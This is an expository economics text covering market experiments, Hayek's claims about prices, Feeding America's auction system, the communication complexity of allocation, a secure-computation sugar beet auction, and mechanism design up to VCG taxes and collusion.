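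Less tidy conditions affect how efficiently people trade. Sherstyuk, Phankitnirundorn and Roberts (2020), in *Randomized Double Auctions*, gave each trader a random "harvest" every period and let everyone buy, sell and resell, as farmers and grain dealers do. Average efficiency started at 65–85% and rose with experience. Traders did worst when there was little to gain from trading. They kept trading anyway, and sometimes left the group worse off than if nobody had traded.

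### Traders with no intelligence

A market can capture nearly all the possible gain from trade even when its traders are not clever. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recalls that students in his course on computerised trading at Carnegie Mellon University wrote trading programs and then asked him to enter one of his own. He and his colleague Dan Gode wrote a single line of code. Buyers bid a random amount between zero and what the good was worth to them, and sellers asked for a random amount between their cost and 200. Twelve copies of this "zero-intelligence" program captured around 99% of the possible gain, about the same as the human students. Sunder and Gode spent months looking for a bug that would explain the result.

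The firewood market shows why random bidding can do so well. Suppose that no price may exceed 100. Ana bids at random between 0 and 90, Eva asks at random between 20 and 100, and Hana asks between 75 and 100. Ana's bid will meet Eva's asking price about one time in three:

70² ÷ (2 × 90 × 80) ≈ 0.34,

but it will meet Hana's only one time in twenty:

15² ÷ (2 × 90 × 25) = 0.05.

Buyers who value a good highly and sellers who can supply it at low cost find partners easily, so the most valuable trades usually happen even though nobody is trying to find them. Gode and Sunder concluded in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993) that a double auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure, regardless of the traders' motives or intelligence.

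Gjerstad and Shachat dispute this on two counts. In their comparison, the prices from the random programs varied about five times as much as those of human traders, so it is misleading to say that they converged. They also reject Gode and Sunder's description of the ban on loss-making bids as a budget constraint that the market imposes. An auctioneer can stop Ana from bidding more money than she has, but only Ana can stop herself from bidding more than the wood is worth to her, because the auctioneer doesn't know what that is. When Gode and Sunder removed the ban, the programs no longer traded efficiently.

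The critics are right on the second point, which matters for the distinction between knowing people's values and combining them. Each trader in a double auction must know, at least roughly, what the item is worth to him or her and act on that value, though the auction can work without clever traders or anyone who knows the whole market.

### Outside the laboratory

Students with assigned values are very different from Hayek's shipper. *Testing the Hayek hypothesis*, by Al-Ubaydli, Boettke and Albrecht, reviews experiments with people who trade in real life. In the main ones, the economist John List went to conventions for sports collectibles and recruited 12 dealers as sellers and 12 visitors as buyers. He told each of them only their own cost or value and let them walk around and bargain as usual. They captured 90% of the possible gain on average, and 95% in the last three of five rounds.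 Children under 13 captured 69%, but those who often traded cards captured 89%.

These are good results for such small markets. The reviewers link them to a theorem by Dubey, Simon and Benassy, which says that two active buyers and two active sellers can be enough for a competitive outcome. The theorem assumes that traders know one another's values, but Hayek denied that they do. The reviewers argue that several rounds of trading can largely substitute for that knowledge.

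They also found exceptions. In one experiment, four sellers could meet in private and agree to keep prices high. Efficiency was 86% when the experimenters announced the exact price of every sale and 91% when they added random errors, probably because accurate prices let the sellers catch anyone who broke the agreement. The difference is only marginally significant, but it complicates Hayek's argument, because public prices that help buyers find a bargain can also help sellers run a cartel. In another study, List sent buyers to offer dealers either a low or a high price for an item whose quality was hard to judge. Dealers from out of town supplied low quality at both prices. Local dealers, who had a reputation to protect, supplied better quality at the higher price, but only after an independent firm began certifying quality.

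None of this research compares a market with a planner, which is the comparison Hayek cared about. The experimenters also assign participants their values, while Hayek thought that people partly discover what they want by taking part in markets.

### Cartels and smoke

Sunder notes that efficiency measures the size of the total gain, not how people share it, and so the usual measure can hide a lot of harm. Suppose the firewood sellers agree to charge 69, sell only Eva's and Finn's loads, and share the proceeds. Their joint gain rises from 46 to 78, and the buyers' gain falls from 59 to 22. The total falls only from 105 to 100, so the market is still 95% efficient, which would count as a success in most experiments.

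Even a competitive market leaves out anyone who neither buys nor sells. Suppose Ivo has asthma and lives downwind, and the smoke from each load does him harm worth 10. Cara and Gus gain 5 from the third trade, so it leaves the village 5 worse off once Ivo is counted. The total is 105 − 30 = 75 with three loads and 100 − 20 = 80 with two. The English economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxes for such cases in 1920. A tax of 10 per load would stop the third trade and leave the first two. But the council would have to learn the size of the harm some other way, because Ivo doesn't buy or sell and no price reflects his illness.

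Ivo could also offer Cara and Gus 7 to call off their trade, and all three would be better off. In his 1982 paper, Smith objects to economists who call for coercion based on an "untested theorem" that markets fail when outsiders are affected. His objection is reasonable when only one man and one load of wood are involved. But if the smoke drifts over a town of thousands, each resident can wait for somebody else to pay, which makes a private deal much less likely.

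### What if the buyers are not equally rich?

Suppose Dev would pay only 30 because that is all his pension allows, and he wants the wood to heat his one room, while Ana wants hers for a sauna. At a price of 52, Ana gets a load and Dev doesn't, which economists would call efficient. If Dev's pension went up and he could bid 80, the equilibrium price would rise to somewhere between 55 and 70, and he would get a load instead of Cara, even though he needed the heat no more than before. The market responds both to how much people want things and to how much money they have, and an observer who sees only the bids can't separate the two.

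Many economists reply that we should give poor people money and leave prices alone, so that prices can keep coordinating people as Hayek described. Somebody then has to decide who is poor and raise the money. An organisation that gives things away faces a simpler version of this problem, and one large American charity has tried the economists' solution.

### Bidding for food without money

Feeding America passes donated food from manufacturers and retailers to about 200 regional food banks, which supply local pantries and soup kitchens. The economist Canice Prendergast, who helped redesign its allocation system, describes the old one in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017). Until 2005, the charity ranked food banks in a queue by how much food they had received relative to a measure of local poverty called the Goal Factor. It offered each truckload to the food bank at the top,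 which had four to six hours to accept or refuse it. If the food bank refused, the charity still counted the load as food it had received.

This was fair in one sense, since the food banks got almost exactly the same weight of food per client. But the charity supplied only a minority of their food and knew little about the rest. It once offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank, which already had a warehouse full of them. It also counted all food by weight, so a pound of potato chips was equal to a pound of peanut butter, as Prendergast (2016) explains in a draft of *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*. It could approach only one food bank at a time, so food sometimes spoiled or the donor lost patience. Hayek would have predicted these failures, even in an organisation with good intentions and a sensible measure of need.

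A committee of food bank directors, staff and four University of Chicago academics spent more than a year on a replacement. Some members disliked the idea of a market. One director, John Arnold, told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." These members mainly feared that food would go to the food banks that were best at raising funds.

The committee's solution was an artificial currency called shares, which food banks can spend only on food within the system. The charity gives each food bank shares in proportion to its Goal Factor. Twice every weekday, food banks submit secret bids for truckloads, and the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. At midnight the charity hands out the shares spent that day, again in proportion to need. If food banks have spent 10,000 shares, one with 2% of the total need gets 200. Food banks can save shares and sell one another food they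 don't want.

The committee put much of its effort into protecting small food banks. They can borrow shares for an expensive load, or bid jointly and split a truckload. Bids are secret so that a large food bank can't assign someone to watch the auction and outbid the others in the last minute. Food banks can also bid less than zero, earning up to 2,000 shares for taking a load that nobody wants.

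The auctions showed that it had been a mistake to treat all food alike. Between 2005 and 2011, a pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Produce was cheap because most food banks already had plenty from other donors, not because they thought it was worthless. The price reflected what was on their shelves, which head office had never been able to see. Food banks with good local supplies bought small amounts of cereal and pasta and left many of their shares unspent, which kept prices down for the poorer ones. Those poorer food banks ended up with 66% more of the cheaper foods and 10% more of the expensive ones than under the old system, and Arnold became one of the new system's keenest users.

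The final version of *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast 2022) estimates that the change to auctions raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year, and saved another $16 million a year in transport. Small food banks received 72% more food per client than large ones. Food donations rose by more than 100 million pounds, but it is harder to know how much of that was due to the auctions, because Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans two months after they began and may have brought in extra donations.

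Prendergast helped build the system he was judging, so an outside check is useful. Altmann, in *Choice by Design*, used bids from 2014 to 2017, including losing ones, to estimate what each food bank needed, and then simulated the old queue. He estimates that the change was worth as much as 32.7% more food and left about 88% of food banks better off. An earlier version of his paper had 17.1%, so the size of the gain depends on the model, but both economists find a large one. Altmann attributes 36% of the gain to food banks being able to show how much they wanted a load, and 48% to the charity offering many loads at once. A planner could also offer many loads at once, so prices may not account for all of the gain.

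The auctions were still running in late 2025, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025). They are good evidence that the ability-to-pay objection is mainly about who holds the money, and that an institution can change who holds it while keeping prices. Some of the old inequality remains, because food banks pay for transport in real dollars. The bids also reflect what directors think their clients need, which may be wrong.

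Feeding America draws on both sides of the planning debate. Bidders set the prices, as Hayek would have wanted, but the centre sets the incomes, as in Lange's scheme. To set incomes, the centre has to compare need in Idaho with need in Los Angeles, an interpersonal comparison that no auction can make for it. Prendergast adds that the currency works because over a million pounds of food arrive every day and the same food banks keep coming back, so a food bank that sees nothing it wants can save its shares for the next day. Saving shares would not help a family that needs somewhere to live this week.

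## How little must people reveal for a good outcome to be found?

A food bank that wants a truckload of cereal sends Feeding America a single number, without describing its shelves. Hayek thought that prices save people this trouble in general, but he compared them only with a planner who collects all the facts. Some other procedure might need less information than a market. Economists and computer scientists have therefore tried to find the least that people must reveal to reach a good outcome, whatever procedure they use. Computer scientists call this minimum the problem's communication complexity, and they usually measure it as the number of bits, or answers to yes-or-no questions, needed in the worst case. They also assume that everyone answers honestly, since giving people a reason to be honest can take extra communication.

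### One bicycle and two people

Segal compares four procedures for giving an object to whichever of two people values it more. For example, the object could be a bicycle that Ida and Jonas each value at 0, 1, 2 or 3. If they value it equally, either may have it.

| Procedure | What Ida and Jonas say | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Full revelation | Both state their values | 4 |
| One-sided revelation | Ida states her value, then Jonas says who gets the bicycle | 3 |
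| Ascending auction | They take turns to say "raise" or "stop" as the price goes up from 0 | 1 to 3 |
| Bisection | Ida says whether her value is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3), then Jonas says who gets the bicycle | 2 |

It takes two bits to identify one of four values, so full revelation by two people takes four bits. One-sided revelation takes one bit fewer because Jonas can compare the two values himself.

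In the auction, each person says "raise" only if the bicycle is worth more to them than the current price. Jonas answers at a price of 0, Ida at 1, and Jonas again at 2. If either says "stop", the other gets the bicycle, and if Jonas says "raise" at 2, he gets it. The auction can end after one bit, so it is a good choice when values are usually low. If all 16 combinations of values are equally likely, it takes 2.125 bits on average, slightly more than bisection.

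Bisection works because Jonas doesn't need to know Ida's exact value. If she says "low", he takes the bicycle unless it is worth 0 to him. When his value is 1, he can't tell whether hers is 0 or 1, but at worst their values are tied. If she says "high", he takes it only if his value is 3.

No procedure can always succeed with fewer than two bits. Suppose Ida and Jonas had the same conversation when both values are 1 as when both are 2. Each of them responds only to their own value and to what they have heard, so they would also have that conversation if Ida's value were 1 and Jonas's 2, or the other way round. But Jonas should get the bicycle in the first case and Ida in the second, and a single conversation can't lead to both results. The same argument applies to any two of the four possible ties, so they need four different conversations, and one bit allows only two.

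If the values could be any number between 0 and 1, Ida might need infinitely many decimals to state hers. But if the village can accept a loss of at most a thousandth, she can round her value and send it in about ten bits, and Jonas's decision takes one more. Accepting a small error often, but not always, saves a lot of communication.

Bits also measure effort imperfectly. Segal points out that it may be easier to say whether something is worth more than 1.5 to you than whether its value is odd or even, although each answer is one bit.

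### Checking an outcome instead of finding it

There are so many possible procedures that proving none could do better is hard. Researchers therefore study an easier task, in which an all-knowing adviser only has to convince an outsider which outcome is best. The adviser announces an outcome and a message, and each person accepts or rejects the message based only on their own preferences. The message verifies the outcome if everyone's acceptance would prove that the outcome is right.

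Verifying an outcome can't take more communication than finding it, because the adviser could read out the conversation Ida and Jonas would have had to find it and ask each of them to confirm their own lines. So if verification needs a certain number of bits, any procedure for finding the outcome needs at least that many.

The more combinations of preferences a message fits, the less it reveals. Suppose the adviser announces that Jonas should get the bicycle because Ida's value is 1 and his is 2. Only one of the 16 combinations of values fits that message. The adviser could instead announce that Jonas should get it at a price of 1. Ida accepts if her value is at most 1, and Jonas accepts if his is at least 1. Six combinations fit this message, so the outsider learns less about both people but can be just as sure that the bicycle is going to the right one.

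Segal shows that the least revealing messages in this example each consist of a winner and a price. Every successful procedure must therefore reveal enough for someone to work out a suitable price, even if it never mentions money. In bisection, if Ida says "low" and Jonas takes the bicycle, an eavesdropper knows that her value is at most 1 and his is at least 1, so a price of 1 would have produced the same outcome. The other three conversations correspond to prices of 0, 2 and 3 in the same way.

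Finding an outcome can be much harder than verifying it. One crude method is to try every possible message until everyone accepts one, but there are more than a million possible 20-bit messages. For some problems, the gap between finding and verifying really is this large.

### How few numbers does a market need?

In the 1970s, Hurwicz proved a version of Hayek's claim about prices, as did Mount and Reiter in *The Informational Size of Message Spaces*. They studied economies in which people trade a fixed stock of divisible goods and have convex preferences, meaning roughly that they like a mixture of two bundles at least as much as the worse of the two. They asked how many numbers a message must contain to verify that the final allocation is efficient. The results exclude allocations such as giving everything to one person, which is efficient but requires no communication.

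With *n* people and *g* kinds of goods, the competitive market needs

*n* × (*g* − 1)

numbers. For three people and four goods, that is nine. Three of them are prices, because one of the goods can serve as the unit in which to price the others. The other six are the amounts of those three goods that two of the people trade. Each person's budget then determines their trade in the fourth good, and the third person has to take the other side of everyone else's trades. A full description of even one person's preferences over all possible bundles could take infinitely many numbers.

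The proof that nine is the minimum uses people who always spend a fixed share of their income on each good. Three shares describe such a person completely, because the fourth is whatever remains, so nine numbers describe three people. No two economies of this kind have the same equilibrium prices and trades. A procedure that used fewer than nine numbers could not distinguish all of these economies, so it would get some allocations wrong.

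This needs one more condition, because a single number with enough decimals can hold several others. Someone could combine 0.123 and 0.456 into 0.142536 by alternating their digits, and send them as one number. But a tiny error that turned 0.199999 into 0.200000 would change the second hidden number from 0.999 to 0. Mount and Reiter ruled out such codes by requiring messages to vary continuously with people's circumstances, and they showed that their result can fail without some condition of this sort. Walker, in *On the informational size of message spaces*, compared several definitions of informational efficiency and found that the market ranks best under some but not others. He argued that it ranks best under the most intuitively appealing definition.

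Jordan (1982) added that, under certain regularity conditions, the competitive market is the only procedure that is efficient, leaves everyone at least as well off as they started, and uses the smallest possible messages.

These are impressive results for Hayek, but they count only the numbers needed to state the final prices and trades. They don't count the wrong prices that Lange's planning board would announce before finding the final ones, or show that the board would find them quickly. The assumptions also exclude many ordinary decisions, such as whether to build a bridge. Nobody can buy half a bridge, and people who share one can't each choose a different amount of it.

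### Why the welfare theorems are not enough

Economists often defend prices with two older results, the fundamental theorems of welfare economics. According to the first, if everyone chooses what they like best at the going prices and the market clears, the outcome is efficient. According to the second, planners who want a particular efficient outcome can find prices that support it if preferences are convex and people start with suitable resources.

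Neither theorem shows that prices are necessary. The first describes what happens when a society uses them, but does not rule out other ways to reach an efficient outcome. The second assumes that somebody already has all the information needed to work out the prices. But a planner with all that information could impose the outcome directly, as Segal (2007) points out in *The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets*.

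An example with one person shows the difference between being able to construct prices and having to reveal them. Ida will watch one of three films, and any film is acceptable except her least favourite. Whichever acceptable film she gets, we could invent ticket prices at which she would have chosen it. But she can also just say that the first film isn't her least favourite, which is enough to choose it. That statement isn't enough to work out suitable prices, because it doesn't reveal which of the other two films she likes less.

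Segal's paper therefore examines when people have to reveal prices, or something like them. It replaces prices with a more general idea, the budget set, which is the set of options a person may choose from. In a shop, prices and income determine this set. In a system that assigns workers to firms, a worker's budget set might be the firms willing to hire her. An outcome and everyone's budget sets form an equilibrium if nobody prefers another option in their own set.

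The theorem depends on a condition called intersection monotonicity. Any message that proves an outcome right also shows which options are no better than that outcome for each person. The condition requires that these comparisons alone be enough to prove the outcome right. When a social goal meets this condition, each person's list of such options serves as their budget set, and every successful procedure must reveal enough to construct these sets. The example of Ida's film doesn't meet the condition, because her statement shows that either the second or the third film is no better than the first, but not which one.

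Several important goals meet the condition, including Pareto efficiency in the sense that no other option would make everyone better off, allocations in which nobody envies anyone else's share, and stable matchings of workers and firms. A matching is stable if no worker and firm both prefer each other to their current partners.

But some goals require more information than budget sets provide. If the winner of the bicycle had to pay the loser half of what it was worth to the winner, so that both gained equally, Jonas would have to reveal his exact value to determine how much he owed Ida. It seems natural that equalising gains would require more information than efficiency, since a price can show that Jonas values the bicycle more than Ida does without showing how much he gains.

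Matching workers to firms shows how much communication people can save. To verify that a matching is stable, it is enough to show that for every worker and firm not matched to each other, at least one prefers what it already has. With 10 firms and 20 workers, there are only 200 pairs. But communicating just one firm's full ranking of every possible group of the 20 workers would take more than 19 million bits. Workers can instead apply to firms in order of preference, while each firm provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best. By Segal's formula, this takes fewer than 5,000 bits in total, provided that firms don't want particular workers only in combination with others.

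### Thirty fields and a billion prices

People often want things in combination. For example, Ida and Jonas might both want land in the same three neighbouring fields. Ida wants to build a racecourse, so all three together are worth 5 to her and anything less is worth nothing. Jonas wants to keep a horse, so any one field is worth 2 to him and extra fields add nothing. The best result is for Ida to get all three.

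Pricing each field separately can't achieve this, because the price of a bundle has to differ from the sum of the prices of its parts. To keep Jonas from buying, each field would have to cost at least 2, so all three would cost at least 6, which is more than Ida would pay. But if any one field costs 2, any two together also cost 2, and all three cost 4, Ida buys all three and Jonas has no reason to buy any.

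Three fields make seven possible bundles (three single fields, three pairs and the full set), and *L* different items make 2^*L* − 1. Nisan and Segal (2006) proved in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that any procedure that always divides *L* items efficiently between two people must reveal a price for every bundle. These prices may also have to differ from person to person.

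The proof resembles the argument about the bicycle. For any list of Ida's values for the seven bundles, we can let Jonas value each bundle at exactly what Ida would lose by giving it up if she had all three fields. Every division is then equally good, because Jonas gains exactly what Ida loses. If two different lists led to the same conversation, that conversation would also take place when Ida's values came from one list and Jonas's were derived from the other. No single division would be best in both of these mixed cases, so each possible list needs its own conversation. People therefore have to communicate as much as if one of them had revealed every value.

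That is only seven numbers for three fields, but 1,073,741,823 for 30. Somebody who stated one number per second, day and night, would take 34 years to get through the list for 30 fields.

Even a nearly efficient outcome can require people to reveal a great deal. With two bidders, an auctioneer can guarantee at least half of the best possible total value by selling everything as a single lot to the higher bidder. Nisan and Segal proved that guaranteeing more than half requires a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of items. For 30 items, their lower bound is about 155 million bits. For some probability distributions of values, even achieving more than half on average requires exponential communication.

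These are worst cases, and many real bidders have simpler preferences. Someone who wants only fields 4, 5 and 6 can say so in one sentence. When people regard the items as substitutes, in a precise sense, one price per item is enough, and the auctioneer can find the prices with a manageable amount of communication. If we know only that each extra item is worth less to a person than the one before, finding an exactly efficient division can still take exponential communication. When the items are identical, an exactly efficient division may need as many numbers as there are items, but the communication needed to get within, say, 1% of the best total grows only with the logarithm of the number of items.

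Computer scientists have since worked out what a procedure can guarantee with a manageable amount of communication. If no bundle is worth more to a bidder than the sum of its parts, the guarantee is half of the highest possible total value, however many bidders there are. Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang (2025), in *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders*, found that the guarantee falls towards a third when many such bidders are joined by some who each want just one particular bundle, even though these newcomers can describe their wishes completely in a few words. The auctioneer has to fit the other bidders' complicated wishes around the newcomers' bundles, so one person's simple request can make it harder to find out what to give everyone else.

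The review *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) concludes from Nisan and Segal's work that whether prices can coordinate people efficiently depends on the structure of their preferences. That is correct, but other methods have the same problem. A central planner, a committee or a computer would need just as much information from the bidders to divide the 30 fields perfectly.

Quoting prices is not always the fastest way to find an outcome. Segal's survey describes a problem that one procedure solves with a number of bits proportional to the number of items. Any procedure that only quotes prices and asks people what they would buy needs exponentially many questions. Anyone who has followed the faster procedure to the end could still work out suitable prices.

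### Asking for less, or hiding the answers

A procedure that needs only a few bits may still collect facts it doesn't need, and those facts may be sensitive. *Contextually Private Mechanisms* (Haupt and Hitzig, 2021) cites a lawsuit in which Texas and other American states accused Google of using advertisers' bids in past auctions to set individual minimum prices for them in later ones. In these auctions, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Someone who bids 20 against bids of 80 and 90 reveals an exact figure, although the auctioneer only needs to know that it is below 80.

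Haupt and Hitzig call a procedure contextually private if every fact the organiser learns about a person made a difference to the outcome, given everyone else's preferences. A descending auction meets this standard. The price falls until somebody accepts it, so the auctioneer learns what the winner will pay, and learns only that everyone else would have paid less. But if the organiser can only ask one person at a time yes-or-no questions, no procedure can meet the standard for the second-price auction, or for any rule that always produces a stable matching. A second-price auction can meet it if the organiser can also ask questions such as how many people would pay more than 50, without learning who they are.

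Another solution is to let people report everything but encrypt their reports so that nobody can read them. With this technique, called secure multiparty computation, several computers jointly calculate a result from data that none of them can see. Cryptographers worked out the theory in the late 1980s. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, by Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, describes the first large practical use, an auction for Danish sugar beet farmers in January 2008.

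Several thousand Danish farmers held contracts to supply beets to Danisco, the country's only sugar beet processor. The European Union had sharply cut its support for the crop, so it made sense to move contracts to the farms that could grow beets most profitably. Farmers had previously traded contracts only occasionally, one buyer with one seller. The organisers planned a national auction that would set a single price. Each farmer would state how much they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices, and the auctioneer would find the price at which supply came closest to demand.

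The difficulty was choosing an auctioneer. Bids reveal how productive and well off a farm is, and Danisco could have used that information when it renegotiated the farmers' contracts. But some farmers owed Danisco money, with their contracts as security, so Danisco would not accept an auction run by the growers' association alone. An outside consultancy would have been very expensive. The organisers therefore divided the auctioneer's job among three computers, controlled by Danisco, the growers' association and the researchers.

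A simplified example shows how the computers could add up bids without seeing them. One farmer wants 100 tons. His computer picks a random number, say 7, and adds it once, twice and three times to make the shares 107, 114 and 121, one for each of the three computers. Any two of them could work out from their shares that the step is 7 and the bid is 100, but one alone could not. A second farmer wants 50 tons and picks 30, which makes 80, 110 and 140. Each computer adds the two shares it has received:

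187, 224, 261.

The step is now 37, so the total demand is 187 − 37 = 150. The computers can find this total without ever putting together the shares of either bid. (In the real system, the numbers wrapped round like the hours on a clock, so that a single share gave no clue to the size of a bid.)

The real computers used a further procedure that revealed only whether demand or supply was larger at a given price, not the totals. They began in the middle of the price range, then moved to the upper half if demand was larger and to the lower half if supply was. Each comparison halved the remaining range, so about 12 were enough to find one price among 4,000. The comparisons revealed nothing beyond the final price, because anyone who knows that price can work out which side was larger at every other price. Finally, the computers revealed the price and the amount each farmer would trade at it,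 along with some bids close to that price if needed to settle a mismatch between supply and demand.

The auction had 1,229 bidders, and production rights for about 25,000 tons of beets changed hands. According to ERCIM News' *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas*, the computation took about half an hour. About 80% of the farmers who answered a survey said it was important to them to keep their bids confidential, although Bogetoft and colleagues admit that most would have had no idea how the system worked.

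The farmers still had to trust all three organisations to follow the procedure, and any two of them could have combined their shares to read every bid. Danisco and the growers' association were unlikely to do this together because they had opposing interests, but either could in principle have done it with the researchers. The system was still a real improvement on giving all the bids to one organisation. The organisers considered simply removing the names from the bids, but decided against it. Anonymous bids would still have shown how much farmers wanted to trade at other prices, which is valuable information for a company with no competitors.

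Secure computation hides what people report, but it doesn't make the reports shorter. A farmer could describe his bid by entering only the prices at which he wanted to change the amount, but a bidder with complicated wishes for 30 fields would still have to work out a billion values before encrypting them. Encryption also couldn't stop a farmer from asking for less than he wanted in the hope of pushing the price down.

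## Why would anyone report their preferences truthfully?

A single farmer had little to gain by misstating his demand in the Danish auction, because one bidder among 1,229 hardly moves the price. But each of the three neighbours by the river could gain by understating what the footbridge is worth to them. Suppose the council lets each of them name an amount to pay, and builds the bridge if the amounts total at least 90. If Marta, Owen and Ruth honestly name 70, 25 and 25, the council builds it. Owen could name 0 and still get the bridge, since the other two would pay 95. Ruth could do the same, and Marta could name 40 if she expected 25 from each of the others. But if all three try this at once, the amounts total only 40 and the bridge isn't built.

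### Free riding

Economists call this free riding. It mainly affects public goods such as uncongested roads, which many people can use at once without leaving less for one another. Paul Samuelson argued in 1954 that people have a selfish interest in pretending to want such goods less than they do, so we can't rely on prices to supply the right amount. If Cara pretends that firewood is worth less to her than it is, she may have to go without it, but Owen can walk across the bridge however little he paid.

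The underlying problem is private information, which one person knows and others can't check. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) gives examples such as insurers who overstate their costs to justify a higher price, and well-insured workers who call in sick when they are healthy.

### Building the strategy into the rules

The revelation principle makes it much easier to find out whether some other mechanism would do better. An equilibrium of a mechanism is a set of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is another mechanism that produces the same outcomes, in which people simply state their preferences and honesty is an equilibrium. A designer can therefore examine only mechanisms of this second kind, instead of every possible set of rules and every strategy people might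 use under each. Allan Gibbard published the first version of the principle in 1973.

Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, explain the proof with an "interface layer" between people and the original mechanism. Suppose Marta's best strategy is to name 60% of what the bridge is worth to her. The council could provide a clerk who asks for her true value and names 60% of it on her behalf. If she says 70, the clerk names 42. She has no reason to lie to the clerk, because the clerk already lowers her figure by as much as she would have.

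So if no honest mechanism can achieve some goal, no mechanism can. But adding a clerk doesn't improve the results. If the neighbours' strategies would have kept the bridge from being built, it won't get built with the clerk either. The principle also doesn't account for the length of the reports, which matters a great deal to someone with a billion bundles to value. And a mechanism can have several equilibria, some of them bad.

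Honesty can be an equilibrium in a strong or a weak sense. A mechanism is strategy-proof if honesty is best for each person whatever the others report. Bayesian incentive compatibility is weaker and requires only that honesty be best on average, given each person's beliefs about the others and assuming the others report honestly.

### Why no voting rule is safe from strategic votes

Majority rule between two options is strategy-proof, since voting against the option you prefer can only hurt you. With three or more options, Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that no acceptable voting rule is. Their theorem is about rules that pick a single winner from the voters' rankings without using chance:

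Suppose voters may submit any ranking and at least three options can win. Then any strategy-proof rule is a dictatorship, meaning that the same voter's favourite among the options that can win is always chosen.

The neighbours' choice between the bridge, the ferry and neither shows how a voter can gain by voting dishonestly. Suppose each of them votes for one option, and the council does nothing if there is a tie. If they all vote honestly, Marta chooses the bridge, Owen the ferry and Ruth neither, so the vote is tied and Marta gets nothing. If Marta votes for the ferry instead, it wins two to one and she gains 10.

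Her false vote also raises the neighbours' total gain from 0 to 13, so strategic voting isn't always harmful. But a strategic voter has to guess how the others will vote. If Owen had been about to vote for the bridge, Marta would have lost it by switching her vote. The theorem implies that such opportunities exist under every rule except dictatorship, but not how often they arise or how often people notice them. Conitzer and Sandholm expected them to matter more when software votes on people's behalf, since an expert needs to write a manipulative program only once.

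Designers can get around the theorem if they know something about the preferences people might have. Conitzer and Sandholm suggest having a computer design a new mechanism for each case. They prove that finding the best one is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast on every large case, but that it becomes manageable if the mechanism may use lotteries. A more common way around the theorem is to assume that people care about money as well as the decision, and that the decision doesn't change how much a unit of money is worth to them.

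### A tax on changing the result

In 1971 the economist Edward Clarke proposed a tax that gives people a reason to report honestly how much they value public goods. Suppose again that the council would charge each neighbour 30 for the bridge, so that their net gains are +40, −5 and −5. The council asks each neighbour for their net gain and builds the bridge if the reports add up to more than zero. It then works out what it would have decided leaving out each person's report in turn. Anyone whose report changed the decision pays a tax equal to the others' total loss from the change.

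| Neighbour | Reported gain | Total for the other two | Decision without this report | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | +40 | −10 | no bridge | 10 |
| Owen | −5 | +35 | bridge | 0 |
| Ruth | −5 | +35 | bridge | 0 |

The three figures add up to 30, so the council builds. Marta changed the outcome, so she pays a tax of 10, the amount the others lose, which leaves her with a gain of 30. Owen and Ruth did not change the outcome and pay no tax.

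Marta can't lower her tax by reporting a smaller gain, because the tax depends only on the others' figures. Her report only determines whether she gets the bridge and pays 10, or gets no bridge and pays nothing. Her true gain is 40, so she prefers the bridge, and she gets it by reporting truthfully. If her true gain were 7, she would rather do without the bridge, and a truthful report would again get her the outcome she prefers.

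Owen could stop the bridge by claiming he would lose 40, as he could when the council weighted votes by stakes. But changing the decision would leave Marta and Ruth worse off by 35 in total, so he would have to pay 35 to avoid a loss of 5.

The council must now decide what to do with Marta's tax of 10. It can't return the money to her, because then she would have nothing to lose by exaggerating. A rebate is safe only if the person who receives it can't influence its size. Giving 5 each to Owen and Ruth would exactly cover their losses, but Owen would then receive half of a tax that depends on his own report. If he claimed to lose 20 instead of 5, Marta's tax would rise to 25, the bridge would still go ahead, and he would receive 12.5. If he and Ruth each claimed to lose 25, the total would be −10 and the bridge wouldn't be built. The simplest solution is to give the money to another village,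 which reduces the neighbours' total gain from 30 to 20.

### The general formula

Clarke's tax belongs to a family of mechanisms named after him, William Vickrey and Theodore Groves. Let *v*ⱼ(*x*) be what person *j* reports that outcome *x* is worth to him or her. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism chooses the outcome *x* with the largest total reported value and charges person *i*

*p*ᵢ = max over *y* of [Σ *v*ⱼ(*y*)] − Σ *v*ⱼ(*x*),

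where both sums include everyone except *i*. The first term is the most that the others could have had if *i*'s wishes didn't count, and the second is what they actually get. For Marta this is 0 − (−10) = 10, and for Owen it is 35 − 35 = 0.

To see why honesty is best, subtract the payment from what *i* truly gets out of the decision. The result is

(*i*'s true value of *x*) + (the others' reported value of *x*) − (a number that *i* can't affect).

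If *i* reports honestly, the mechanism chooses the *x* that maximizes the sum of the first two terms, so *i* cannot do better by lying.

For a single object, the formula gives Vickrey's second-price auction of 1961. If a bicycle is worth 3 to Jonas and 1 to Ida, Jonas gets it and pays 1, its value to Ida. Groves showed that honesty remains best if each person's payment also includes any amount that depends only on the other people's reports. *On the Communication Requirements of Verifying the VCG Outcome* (Lahaie and Parkes, 2008) states that every efficient strategy-proof mechanism in which people state their preferences directly must have this form, if the range of possible preferences has no gaps.

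That leaves designers few ways to avoid the mechanism's drawbacks. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that no such mechanism can guarantee balanced payments if people's values can be any numbers. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found that payments can balance if honesty only needs to be best on average, but some people may then expect to lose by taking part.

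VCG mechanisms are also vulnerable to collusion. Suppose Owen and Ruth agree that each will claim to lose 50. The total is then −60, so the council rejects the bridge. It would also have rejected the bridge without Owen's report, because Ruth's 50 alone outweighs Marta's 40, and the same is true without Ruth's. Since neither report changed the decision on its own, neither of them pays any tax, and Marta loses the 30 she would have gained after tax. Owen and Ruth have to trust each other, because if only one of them lies, the liar pays 35.

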